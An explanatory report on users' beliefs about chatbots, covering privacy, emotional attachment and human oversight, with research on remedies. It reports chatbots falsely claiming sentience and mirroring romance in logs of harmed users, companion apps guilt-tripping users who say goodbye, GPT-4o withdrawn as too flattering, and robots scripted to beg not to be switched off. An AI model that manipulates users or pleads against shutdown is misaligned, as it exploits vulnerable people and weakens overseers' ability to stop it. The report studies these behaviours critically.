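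ChatGPT's memory feature can save a note, such as "worried about a lump", which the software can add to the text the model receives in later conversations. The note is separate from the chat, so deleting the chat does not delete it. If the user shares her account with her husband, he may be more likely to learn about the lump from a later answer than from anything OpenAI does with its training data.

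Courts can override a user's choice to delete chats. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have erased, including those that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September.

Policies also change. Anthropic did not ordinarily train its models on consumers' chats until 2025, when it began asking users for permission. For users who agreed, it said it would keep chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. A user who correctly believed that their chats were not used for training could have clicked "accept" without reading and kept that belief after it became false.

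### What users think happens to it

Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 19 ChatGPT users about what they thought happened to their messages (*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, 2023). The table shows the main explanations they gave. Most participants gave one for each question.

| Question | Participant's picture | People |
|---|---|---|
| How does ChatGPT produce an answer? | By something like magic, or in a black box | 4 |
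| | By searching the internet or a database and combining the results | 8 |
| | By predicting one word after another with a trained model | 6 |
| How do messages improve ChatGPT? | They show whether users liked its answers | 8 |
| | They become training data and can affect later answers | 10 |

People who thought messages were used only to measure satisfaction had trouble seeing how their details could reach anyone else. One of them did not understand how a zip code in a question might affect a future answer.

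People who know how the model works may be more likely to think of their messages as training data. Five of the six people who described the model as predicting words thought of their messages this way, compared with five of the twelve who described it as magic or a search. Two of those last five thought that the training affected only a personal version of ChatGPT. But all six people in the word-prediction group had technical backgrounds, and both groups were very small.

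Fourteen of the 19 did not know they could opt out of training. One who did know was surprised that OpenAI used his messages by default even though he paid for the service.

People also misunderstand the memory features that chatbots have since gained. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) examined beliefs about the kind of memory described above, in which software retrieves stored notes. A substantial group of participants thought that a chatbot remembered things only within one conversation. Others thought memory was part of the training data or a way of actively processing information, and many said they did not understand it.

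The belief that each conversation is separate was true of earlier chatbots, and everyday use can seem to confirm it. Some participants opened a new chat when the chatbot got stuck on a bad instruction. This often works because the new conversation starts without the old text, but it does not erase the saved notes. Like Kempton's valve theory of thermostats, the belief leads people to good decisions about some problems and bad decisions about others.

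*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) claims that most users assume sensitive disclosures stay within a single session, but its data can't establish this. The paper compares about 180,000 conversations to the memories ChatGPT stored. These records show what people typed and what the system kept, but not what people believed.

### When private chats became public

In April 2025, Meta released an AI app with a public feed. By June, TechCrunch and others had found personal conversations there, including one in which a user asked for help with a character reference and gave the full name of an employee in legal trouble. Meta pointed out that chats stayed private unless users chose to share them, which took more than one step. Some users had presumably misunderstood where the share button would send their conversation. Others may have posted as a joke, and the posts alone aren't enough to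 distinguish the jokes from the mistakes.

A month later, *Fast Company* reported that Google's search results included nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI said users had created a link and then ticked a box to make the chat discoverable. It removed the option within days because it made accidental sharing too easy. Many people treat a long, unguessable link as private, so a user could know that a conversation had a web address and still not expect strangers to find it.

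Something similar had already happened on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues drew on a collection of 50,496 ChatGPT conversations people had shared through ShareGPT, a browser extension, between December 2022 and March 2023. They note that these people may not have expected the conversations to appear on a public website. The collection then became popular for training other models. In the sample the researchers read, users had revealed other people's personal details as well as their own.

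Courts have also had to decide whether conversations with a chatbot are confidential. In February 2026, a federal court in New York ruled that prosecutors in Bradley Heppner's securities fraud case could use defence notes he had drafted with Claude. Agents had found the notes when they searched Heppner's home, so prosecutors did not have to get them from Anthropic. *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) uses the case to warn other users.

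Judge Jed Rakoff held that attorney–client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, did not cover the notes. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. He also could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' conversations and disclose them to others, including government authorities. Sending the notes to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

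The same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected a plaintiff's ChatGPT material in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case. The plaintiff had no lawyer, and the judge treated the material as work product, meaning preparation for a lawsuit. People can lose that protection by letting their opponent see the material, but the judge did not think typing it into ChatGPT amounted to that. Rakoff had rejected Heppner's work-product claim, partly because Heppner had lawyers but acted without their direction.

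A user therefore can't work out their legal position just by knowing where a message is stored. Heppner could have known exactly what Anthropic did with his notes and still have been wrong about whether they were privileged. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) summarises a *Washington Post* report on "a growing number of Americans" whose chatbot conversations have become public in court.

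### Contradiction, ignorance or a trade?

Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for the gap between people's stated concern for privacy and their behaviour. Someone who worries about privacy but confides in a chatbot would be contradicting themselves if they believed both that nobody else could read the conversation and that the company's staff could. But they may not know where their messages go, or they may know and think the help is worth the risk.

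Zhang and colleagues' interviews contain evidence for both of these other explanations, sometimes in the same person. Eight participants accepted the risks to get the benefits. The paper's title comes from one of them, P15, who called this trade-off "a fair game". But P15 did not know what the trade-off involved, and was among the participants who thought of ChatGPT as a kind of magic, believed that messages were used only to measure the quality of its answers, and had not heard of the opt-out.

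Ignorance is less likely to explain why P16 told ChatGPT that he missed his dead brother and shared many memories of him. "He wanted to know everything," P16 said of the chatbot. Yet P16 thought that humans helped to produce its answers, knew that his messages could become training data, and was one of the five who knew about the opt-out. He also sometimes withheld or falsified sensitive details. He may have felt that his grief was not a secret, or that nobody could trace it to him, and in either case he would not have been contradicting himself.

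Fifteen of the 19 participants limited what they disclosed by disguising or removing personal details or by asking only general questions. Nine justified what they did share by saying that their data was already available elsewhere, such as on social media. This is closer to resignation than to trading privacy for a benefit, since they thought they had little privacy left to lose.

If ignorance of the risks were the main cause, explaining them should make people more careful. Sixteen participants had not mentioned that models can memorise training data, so the researchers told them. Four became more concerned, and three of those said they might change what they shared. Eight others were unconcerned, mainly because they thought they had shared nothing sensitive or that nobody could link the data to them. The researchers did not check whether anyone's behaviour changed afterwards. Memorisation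 is also a rather abstract danger, and people might react more strongly if they learned that a family member could see a saved note.

People may also care more about who learns something than about how many copies exist. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy is violated when information leaves the social context a person intended it for. A participant called P8 hoped her professors would never find out that she used AI to write emails, but she still told the AI what the emails were about.

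P8 also comes closest to being inconsistent. She thought it acceptable to give an AI research data that included other people's full names and personal experiences, but was uncomfortable with others sharing her data in the same way. She could hold this double standard about people without having inconsistent beliefs about the AI.

Researchers could look for a real contradiction by stopping people as they send a personal message and asking who will be able to read it and whether they would mind. A person who says "nobody", and an hour later explains that the company stores everything, has contradicted themselves or forgotten something they know. Someone who says "the company's staff, and I don't mind" has knowingly given up some privacy to use the AI. But many people may have no settled belief until a researcher asks. When Zhang and colleagues asked P8 how ChatGPT turned her message into an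 answer, she called it a black box and said, "I never thought about that before."

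## Does attachment to an AI make people less willing to question it or switch it off?

People who regularly confide in a chatbot may grow attached to it, and people find it hard to doubt or abandon a friend. Attached users have protested when companies changed or withdrew an AI, and in one experiment about 30% of the people who heard a robot beg not to be switched off left it on. There is less evidence that attachment stops people from questioning what an AI tells them, and the most striking cases involve people who were seriously harmed. Much of this behaviour also makes sense without any false or contradictory belief about the AI.

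### A one-sided relationship that answers back

In 1956, the social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described the "para-social relationships" that audiences form with people on radio and television. A presenter looks into the camera and talks as if to a friend, and someone who watches every week comes to feel that they know the presenter, even though the presenter doesn't know they exist.

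The idea of a parasocial relationship fits chatbots only partly. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that relationships with AI companions are more symmetric than most parasocial ones, because the AI responds immediately to what the user says. Someone watching a TV presenter can't change what the presenter says next.

In another respect, the chatbot's user may have the more one-sided relationship. The viewer is right that the presenter has feelings, and wrong only in thinking that some of them are about the viewer. A chatbot's replies are about the user, but the chatbot may not feel anything. The company that runs it can also change its personality overnight.

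### Does it matter what people think they are talking to?

People feel less close to a partner when they believe it is an AI, even if its words are the same. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this with 492 students. Each student spent about 15 minutes writing answers to questions and reading a partner's answers. Some students got small-talk questions, and others got personal ones, such as what they valued most in a friendship.

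The partner's answers were written in advance, either by other students or by PaLM 2, a Google language model answering as fictional students. Participants then showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles. The table gives the averages for the personal questions. The last row is an estimate from the published averages.

| What the researchers told participants | A person wrote the answers | An AI wrote the answers |
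|---|---|---|
| The partner is human | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| The partner is an AI | About 3.7 | About 3.7 |

The experiment doesn't establish that AI outperformed humans "only when labelled as human", as the paper's full title says. The results in the table seem consistent with that claim, but when the researchers tested whether the AI's advantage depended on the label, the result was not significant (p = 0.155).

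The label itself had a clearer effect. Participants who thought their partner was an AI felt less close to it than those who thought it was human (3.7 against 4.2), and wrote about 8% less. They still felt about one point closer at the end of the conversation than near the beginning, compared with 1.2 points for the other group. Believing that a partner is an AI seems to weaken a new bond without preventing it, though 15 minutes is too short for deep attachment to form.

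A user's bond with an AI can also grow or shrink while their belief about what the AI is stays the same. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues had 100 people talk to two versions of GPT-4.1, one imitating their own personality and the other its opposite. All knew both were AIs but felt closer to the one that resembled them.

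### When Replika changed

In February 2023, the company behind Replika removed erotic role play from the companion chatbot. Italy's data protection authority had ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Companions that had flirted with their users now replied "let's change the subject". In March, the company let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

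De Freitas and colleagues compared 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit before and after the change. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 0.13% of posts (4) to 0.65% (63). The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. In 60, the user was sad about changes to their Replika, and 40 described losing it altogether.

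Upset users had more reason to post than contented ones, so we can't infer from these figures how many users were distressed. Some of the anger was also the ordinary anger of customers who had lost something they had paid for. The word "refund" appeared in 3 posts before the change and 321 after it.

De Freitas and colleagues think people grieved because their companion seemed to have lost its identity. It had the same name and face but no longer behaved like the same character. To test this, they asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. People who imagined their companion staying the same expected to mourn little (8 on a 100-point scale), while those who imagined it turning cold and rejecting them expected to mourn much more (51). An option to restore the old version reduced the score for the cold companion to 39.

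The experiment shows that people expect such a change to hurt. It provides less evidence about why, because rejection is painful even when the person who rejects you is clearly the same person as before. An imagined loss may also feel different from a real one.

Strong attachment to Replika does not seem to require a firm belief that it is conscious. *Chatbots as Social Companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) surveyed 82 regular users in January and February 2023. On average they rated its consciousness at 4.0 out of 7, the midpoint of the scale, compared with 3.0 among 135 people who did not use it. They also liked the idea of Replika developing into a living being (5.7 out of 7), which suggests that many did not think it was one yet. The averages may reflect a mix of convinced believers and sceptics.

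Users who thought Replika was more conscious also reported more benefit to their social lives (a correlation of 0.44). Thinking it was conscious may have made the relationship more rewarding, or finding the relationship rewarding may have made people more inclined to think it was conscious.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. GPT-4o had been the default model for more than a year. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored it as an option for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, that could have been hundreds of thousands of people.

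*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for things like work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief.

Many of the mourners knew they were mourning software. One wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", which ties Rui's identity to a particular model. Another wrote "Rest in latent space, my love", using a technical term for the numerical representations inside a model. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over the loss of "a friend of my heart". The user also called this friend "the previous model" and asked OpenAI to let people select it again.

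These people were not necessarily contradicting themselves. Someone can grieve for a childhood home without believing that it had feelings, and can at least as easily grieve that way for a chatbot that comforted them every night. One user told OpenAI that GPT-4o was "not just LLM, code to me", which is consistent with believing that it was also code. Other users wrote that it had a soul, but they may have meant this figuratively, as a musician might when saying that a recording has no soul.

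How people understand a companion may affect what they do when they lose it. Lai describes a 2024 study by Jaime Banks of users whose companion app, Soulmate, had shut down. Some thought of the companion as a person, and others as an idea, data, a platform or a mere function. Users who thought it could be moved tried to recreate it on another service, while those who thought it was bound to the app mourned it as a death. Lai argues that #Keep4o users mostly held the second view. They could not take companions such as Rui elsewhere, so they put pressure on OpenAI.

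Attachment was the most common reason users gave for wanting to keep GPT-4o, but most posts that gave a reason did not mention it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examined 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and used a language model to classify the 22,879 that gave a reason, with up to two reasons per post. Trust or a continuing relationship appeared in 37% of these, the model's style or the quality of its answers in 31%, users' rights in 29% and the lack of an equal replacement in 28%.

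The campaign matters for oversight because a company may need to withdraw a model that turns out to be unsafe. OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and later presented less emotional reliance on the AI as an improvement in GPT-5. Wu quotes an OpenAI employee who called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal.

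Users' attachment to GPT-4o made it harder to switch off, to some extent, in August 2025, when OpenAI gave in to objections and restored the model within days. However, the company said it did so because some paying users needed more time to switch and preferred the model's warmth, and it retired GPT-4o six months later. The users who objected were not necessarily failing at oversight either, since they could judge whether GPT-5 helped them as much as GPT-4o had, and a company can be wrong about that.

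### Delusional spirals

Oversight can also fail in private, when someone trusts a chatbot so much that they stop questioning it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examines 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who were psychologically harmed by using them. Some came to believe that they had discovered faster-than-light travel or had supernatural powers. One, who believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide.

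The paper reports that all 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient and expressed friendship or romantic interest. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient, often after the user had shown affection. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

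Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The chatbot's replies may have kept people talking, but people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to write romantic messages and to continue the conversation.

The way the researchers chose the logs made a high figure likely, which limits what we can conclude from "all 19". They recruited people who said a chatbot had harmed them, many through a support group and some through journalists. They also left out logs with no sign of delusion, and they counted treating the chatbot as sentient as one such sign.

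Longer logs are also more likely to contain at least one message wrongly flagged as treating the chatbot as sentient. Another language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the majority view of human raters on 78% of a test sample. An average log contained about 20,600 messages. If half of those came from the user and the labelling model wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them, it would flag about ten messages in the log of someone who had never treated the chatbot as sentient. When the researchers summarised each log as a whole, they listed discussions of AI sentience among the main themes in only nine of the 19.

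The study can't show how common such beliefs are among ordinary users, or whether a chatbot caused them in these 19 people. To answer those questions, researchers would need logs from a random sample of users and some record of what they believed beforehand. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o, but it was ChatGPT's default model for much of the relevant period, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o was more dangerous than other models.

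The logs contain examples of attachment interfering with oversight. One user saved a message describing the chatbot's personality and pasted it into new conversations to preserve it despite the company's safeguards. Another realised that the chatbot might have lied. This user wrote "you're just an AI", suggested that it might not have known it was lying, and decided to stay because "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

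That user had noticed the error and knew what the chatbot was. They excused the error because they judged the chatbot as they would a friend, who deserves another chance after an honest mistake. That standard works badly for a source of information, because someone who keeps forgiving its errors will keep being misled.

It's unclear whether milder attachment has a milder version of this effect. In Kadambi's experiment, described earlier, a warmer manner raised trust in a chatbot only slightly, but participants had only just started using it. To test this, researchers could follow new users of a companion app for several months and occasionally have the app give them wrong but harmless advice. If users catch fewer errors as they become more attached to the app, but catch just as many as before in an equally familiar app they aren't attached to, attachment is probably the cause.

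### Robots that beg

Experiments with robots have more directly tested people's reluctance to switch off a machine. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), participants played a game with a talking, cat-like robot and then had to switch it off while it pleaded with them not to. They hesitated about three times as long when the robot had been intelligent and agreeable as when it had been neither. According to WGBH's *No Mercy for Robots* (2013), people took around 35 seconds to switch off the helpful version, and some apologised to it or argued with it first.

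All the participants eventually switched the robot off. But Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* notes that a scientist was watching and required them to do it, so the experiment measured how long people delayed and could hardly have measured whether they would refuse.

Slashdot's *New Study Finds It's Harder To Turn Off a Robot* describes a 2018 experiment in which Aike Horstmann and colleagues had 89 volunteers work through two tasks with Nao, a small humanoid robot, supposedly to improve its software. The volunteers were then free to switch it off. For about half of them, Nao objected, said it was afraid of the dark and begged to stay on. Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left it on, and the other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people who had heard no objection. With so few participants, the true rate of refusal could plausibly be anywhere from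 19% to 45%.

Horstmann's team also had Nao chat sociably with some participants and stick to the task with others. People hesitated longest when the businesslike robot objected, although the friendly one should have been harder to switch off if attachment caused the reluctance. One explanation is that a plea is more surprising from a machine that has shown no sign of a personality. The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) suggests others, including that people found the chatty robot annoying or saw through its emotional appeal. Neither group knew the robot long enough to become attached to it.

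Switching off a chatbot is also less clear-cut than switching off a robot. Closing the window only stops one conversation, and the same model keeps answering other people. Deleting the chatbot's saved memory may feel more serious, since it removes what made the companion specific to its user. Bartneck told Popular Science that people hesitate most when a robot would lose its memory or personality. This fits how Replika's users reacted when their companions changed but were still switched on.

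A chatbot can make it difficult even to end a conversation. Moore and colleagues cite *Emotional manipulation by AI companions*, a 2025 paper led by De Freitas, which found that companion apps often reply to a goodbye with guilt-inducing messages or a tempting hint of something more to say. In its experiments, such replies kept people talking longer, mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. These people may have stayed without any concern for the chatbot's feelings.

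### When is it reasonable to hesitate?

The Register reports that the most common reason people left Nao on was that they felt sorry for it, followed by not wanting to act against its will. A couple of people were afraid of spoiling the experiment. The second reason sounds like a moral belief, since it implies that the robot has a will that deserves respect. Pity is harder to classify, because a person may feel it because they believe the robot is frightened, or may feel it automatically, as an audience does for a character in a film, and then make up a reason.

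Some simple changes to the experiment could help separate these possibilities. If researchers told people in advance that the robot would beg, people who hesitate out of surprise should hesitate less. If people heard the same plea every day for a week, an automatic reaction should weaken, but people who thought it was wrong to switch the robot off should still think so. Offering to save the robot's memory first should reassure people who worried about erasing it, but not those who thought the robot's wishes mattered.

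A moral objection to switching off an AI may be justified. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that some AI systems have a realistic possibility of soon being conscious or having interests of their own, and that companies should prepare now. They do not claim that current chatbots are conscious. They argue that people can have a reason to avoid harming something without being sure that it can be harmed, just as a driver brakes for a shape in the road that may only be a bag.

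How much weight to give possible harm to an AI from stopping it depends on the harm it might cause if left on. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that stopping an AI agent would harm it, and a 20% chance that letting it continue would harm her customers. To justify leaving it on, the harm to the agent would have to be more than 20 times as serious as the harm to the customers. If she can pause the agent and keep its memory, stopping it probably does even less harm, which further weakens the case for leaving it on. A reversible stop may also be easier for an attached user to accept, since the option to restore an old companion reduced expected mourning in De Freitas's experiment.

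An AI's plea to stay on should count for little when a user decides whether to switch it off. Like the Replit agent's remark about panic, the plea may only resemble what a person would say. The Nao robot's statement that it feared the dark was not evidence that it was afraid, because researchers had scripted it, and developers can train a language model to beg or to say that it doesn't mind. A user can therefore take AI welfare seriously and still switch off a chatbot that asks her not to.

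## Can users' beliefs be made more accurate, and does that improve oversight?

Companies, teachers and regulators can try to correct people's beliefs about AI by describing it better, displaying its confidence level, or making people think before they accept its answers. These remedies should change what people believe and also help them catch more errors or refuse more harmful actions. Most trials have measured only one of these effects, and a remedy can have one without the other. The alternative is to design AI systems that people can oversee tolerably well even when their beliefs are muddled.

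### Describing the AI differently

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran both tests in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They showed Americans one of three videos, each under five minutes long. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. A fourth group watched no video.

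In November 2024, 470 people rated how much language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, on a seven-point scale. Those who had watched the companion video gave an average of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They rated the models about half a point higher on both thinking and feeling, but no higher on physical sensation. The machine and tool videos made no clear difference to these ratings.

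In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the videos to a new sample of 604 people, who also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, regardless of whether they were right. For example, Theta might say that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then add that diving there is completely banned.

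The companion video again changed what people believed, but not how much they relied on Theta. All four groups agreed with Theta between 74% and 77% of the time. The machine video didn't change beliefs, but it did change reliance. People who watched it agreed with self-contradictory answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all the groups. They agreed with consistent answers 87% of the time, slightly more than the average of 85%, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious.

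Noticing a contradiction gives users a good reason to check an answer. In this experiment, however, self-contradictory answers were right as often as the others, so rejecting more of them would not by itself have improved anyone's score. The machine video may also have changed a belief the questionnaire didn't cover. Someone who learns how a model generates text may start to expect contradictions without changing their mind about whether it has intentions.

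*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe et al., 2020) tested how the description of a chatbot affects people's opinions of it when its behaviour stays the same. In the study, 260 people planned a trip with a "chatbot" that was secretly a human operator, who did not know how the researchers had described it. People found it more usable, and were more willing to cooperate with it and use it again, when the description suggested low competence (such as a toddler) than when it suggested high competence (such as a shrewd executive). Khadpe and colleagues think that people judge a system against their expectations. But in a further study, people were keener to try a system that sounded competent, which gives companies a commercial reason to overpromise. The experiments measured what people thought of the chatbot, not whether they caught its mistakes.

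Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, told people that a chatbot was caring, manipulative or without motives. Those who thought it was caring rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. This compares people by what they came to believe, not by what they were told, so people already inclined to like the chatbot may have been more likely to think it cared. The news site Freethink reports that fewer than half of those told the chatbot was manipulative believed it. A warning like this can therefore fail to change users' beliefs, whether or not changing them would improve oversight.

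Freethink also reports that conversations grew more positive over time when users believed the chatbot was empathetic, and more negative when they believed it was malicious. Such beliefs may reinforce themselves. For example, a user who expects kindness may write kindly, get a kind reply, and take it as confirmation.

Some critics want journalists and companies to stop writing that AI "thinks" or "decides", because they worry it misleads readers. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some read versions with humanlike wording, such as "how they think", and others read plainer versions, such as "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after the reading, the researchers measured 13 views, such as who is to blame when AI does harm and whether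 it will replace doctors. For 12 of them, the evidence suggested that the wording had little or no effect.

After reading articles about the dangers of AI, another 97 people had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so a single reading can change some views. The content of an article seems to matter more than its choice of verbs, though years of exposure to humanlike wording could have an effect that researchers can't detect in one session. A chatbot's manner may matter more than what people read about it. Kadambi and colleagues found that people trusted a warmer chatbot more and saw it as more human.

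### Displaying how sure the AI is

Users could check more selectively if they knew which answers were doubtful. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a medicine. Many screenshots indicated high or low confidence with a label, a percentage or a sentence.

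People rated the accuracy of answers with a high confidence score (85%) at 3.77 out of 5, and of those with a low score (30%) at 3.62. That difference is tiny given how far apart the scores were. On average, people still rated the low-confidence answers as more accurate than not. The experiment collected opinions about a screenshot, so it doesn't show whether a low score would make someone look up the right dose.

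The effect may be weak partly because people don't know what "confidence" means. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users. Some took a percentage to mean the probability that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked. Someone who reads "85% confident" as "already checked" may see less need to check the answer than someone who reads it as a 15% chance of error.

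Several interviewees moved from one meaning to another within the same interview. This is rare and fairly direct evidence that one person can hold conflicting pictures of an AI. But it comes from a few people discussing designs they had just seen, and they may have been working out a meaning as they talked.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, measured how different displays of an AI's uncertainty affected what people did. They asked 192 people eight hard medical questions and gave them an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. Each of the other groups saw one of three displays: a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words the model was least sure of.

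The table includes d′, a measure of how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones. We can calculate it from how often they agreed with each kind of answer.

| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | d′ | Final answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 0.9 | 66% |
| One score for the answer | 77% | 55% | 0.6 | 62% |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% | 0.9 | 65% |
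| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 1.0 | 65% |

No display made people's final answers significantly more accurate. Shading raised agreement with the AI by about six percentage points whether the AI was right or wrong, so it mostly made people less willing to object. Perhaps people thought they could trust the unshaded words.

The step-by-step diagram had a more worrying effect. People who saw it followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web less (25% against 34%). They seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking, although its scores came from the same model that had written the answers. Language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers for the quality of their scores. More reliable scores might help more, but people would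 still have to know how to use them.

### Making people think first

If people see an AI's answer first, they may start from it and look only for reasons to agree. To prevent this, a designer can make users commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier trials in which this and similar methods, known as cognitive forcing, reduced automation bias in simple one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But three of these methods failed in an experiment in which 373 people used AI recommendations to judge the risk of violence in psychiatric cases.

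Answering before seeing an AI's advice does not ensure that people keep a correct answer. The physicians who used CORA, the dermatology AI, answered first, yet they often abandoned a correct answer when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong one. They might have done so even more often if they had seen CORA's answer first, but the study had no such group for comparison.

Other prompts appear after the AI has produced something. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, and another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

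People who looked for assumptions overlooked fewer errors than those who considered changes, but not significantly fewer than those who had no prompt. However, in a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions appears to have made people less accurate than having no prompt, with odds of an accurate judgement 0.45 times as high.

The adjusted analysis may contain a coding mistake. It reverses the order of the four groups in the raw results, and it shows the tasks with planted errors as easier when the raw results show them as harder. Both reversals would be explained if the analysis had accidentally predicted inaccurate judgements instead of accurate ones. If so, looking for assumptions more than halved the odds of a wrong judgement, which would be one of the better results for any remedy. Until someone checks, the experiment is weak evidence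 for or against looking for assumptions.

Participants rated the combination of both prompts as the most helpful, but it did not make them significantly more accurate than having no prompt. Their ratings would therefore not have helped designers choose a prompt.

Forcing people to think also takes time, and an AI saves little work if its user has to do the task first. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. This suggests that making checks easier may work better than demanding more effort from users.

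### Citations

Citations should make answers easier to check, since following a link is quicker than searching for a source. But the students who used Copilot in the study by Seymour and colleagues trusted its answers more because they had citations, and usually didn't open them. The researchers also examined Copilot's output and found that its wrong citations seemed as plausible as its wrong answers. A reader who takes the presence of a citation as proof is therefore more confident in the answer but no better protected from errors.

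Even students who wanted to check an answer often planned to use a search engine, which is where they thought Copilot had found it. The search may return the same unreliable page, so this check is not fully independent, but it would still catch cases where Copilot had misread a good source.

Seymour and colleagues suggest adding a button that runs the user's question as an ordinary web search, but did not test one. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to see the source passage beside the claim it supports. That would have helped the student who asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, because the passage would have been about talking to people in distress. But the software would need to copy the passage directly from the page, since a language model that rewrites it could repeat the mistake.

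### What European law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those used to screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help decide asylum claims. Most everyday uses of chatbots and coding agents are not covered. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person who oversees a high-risk system must be able to:

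- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and spot anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

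Article 14 covers both beliefs and actions, but it is based on the assumption that accurate beliefs will help people act well. The evidence for this is mixed. The physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically, but ChatGPT's errors still misled them. People can know about automation bias and still be subject to it.

Before the AI Act became law, Ben Green made a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that such policies require. Worse, the policies can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable because a person is supposedly watching it, and that person may then be blamed for its mistakes.

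Whether weak oversight is better than none depends on what an agency would have done without it. Suppose a welfare agency's algorithm wrongly rejects 100 claims, and the clerk who reviews its decisions catches 15 of the errors. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, the clerk has helped 15 people. But if the agency adopted it only because a clerk would be checking, the promise of oversight has led to 85 wrong rejections, minus any mistakes the staff would have made without the algorithm.

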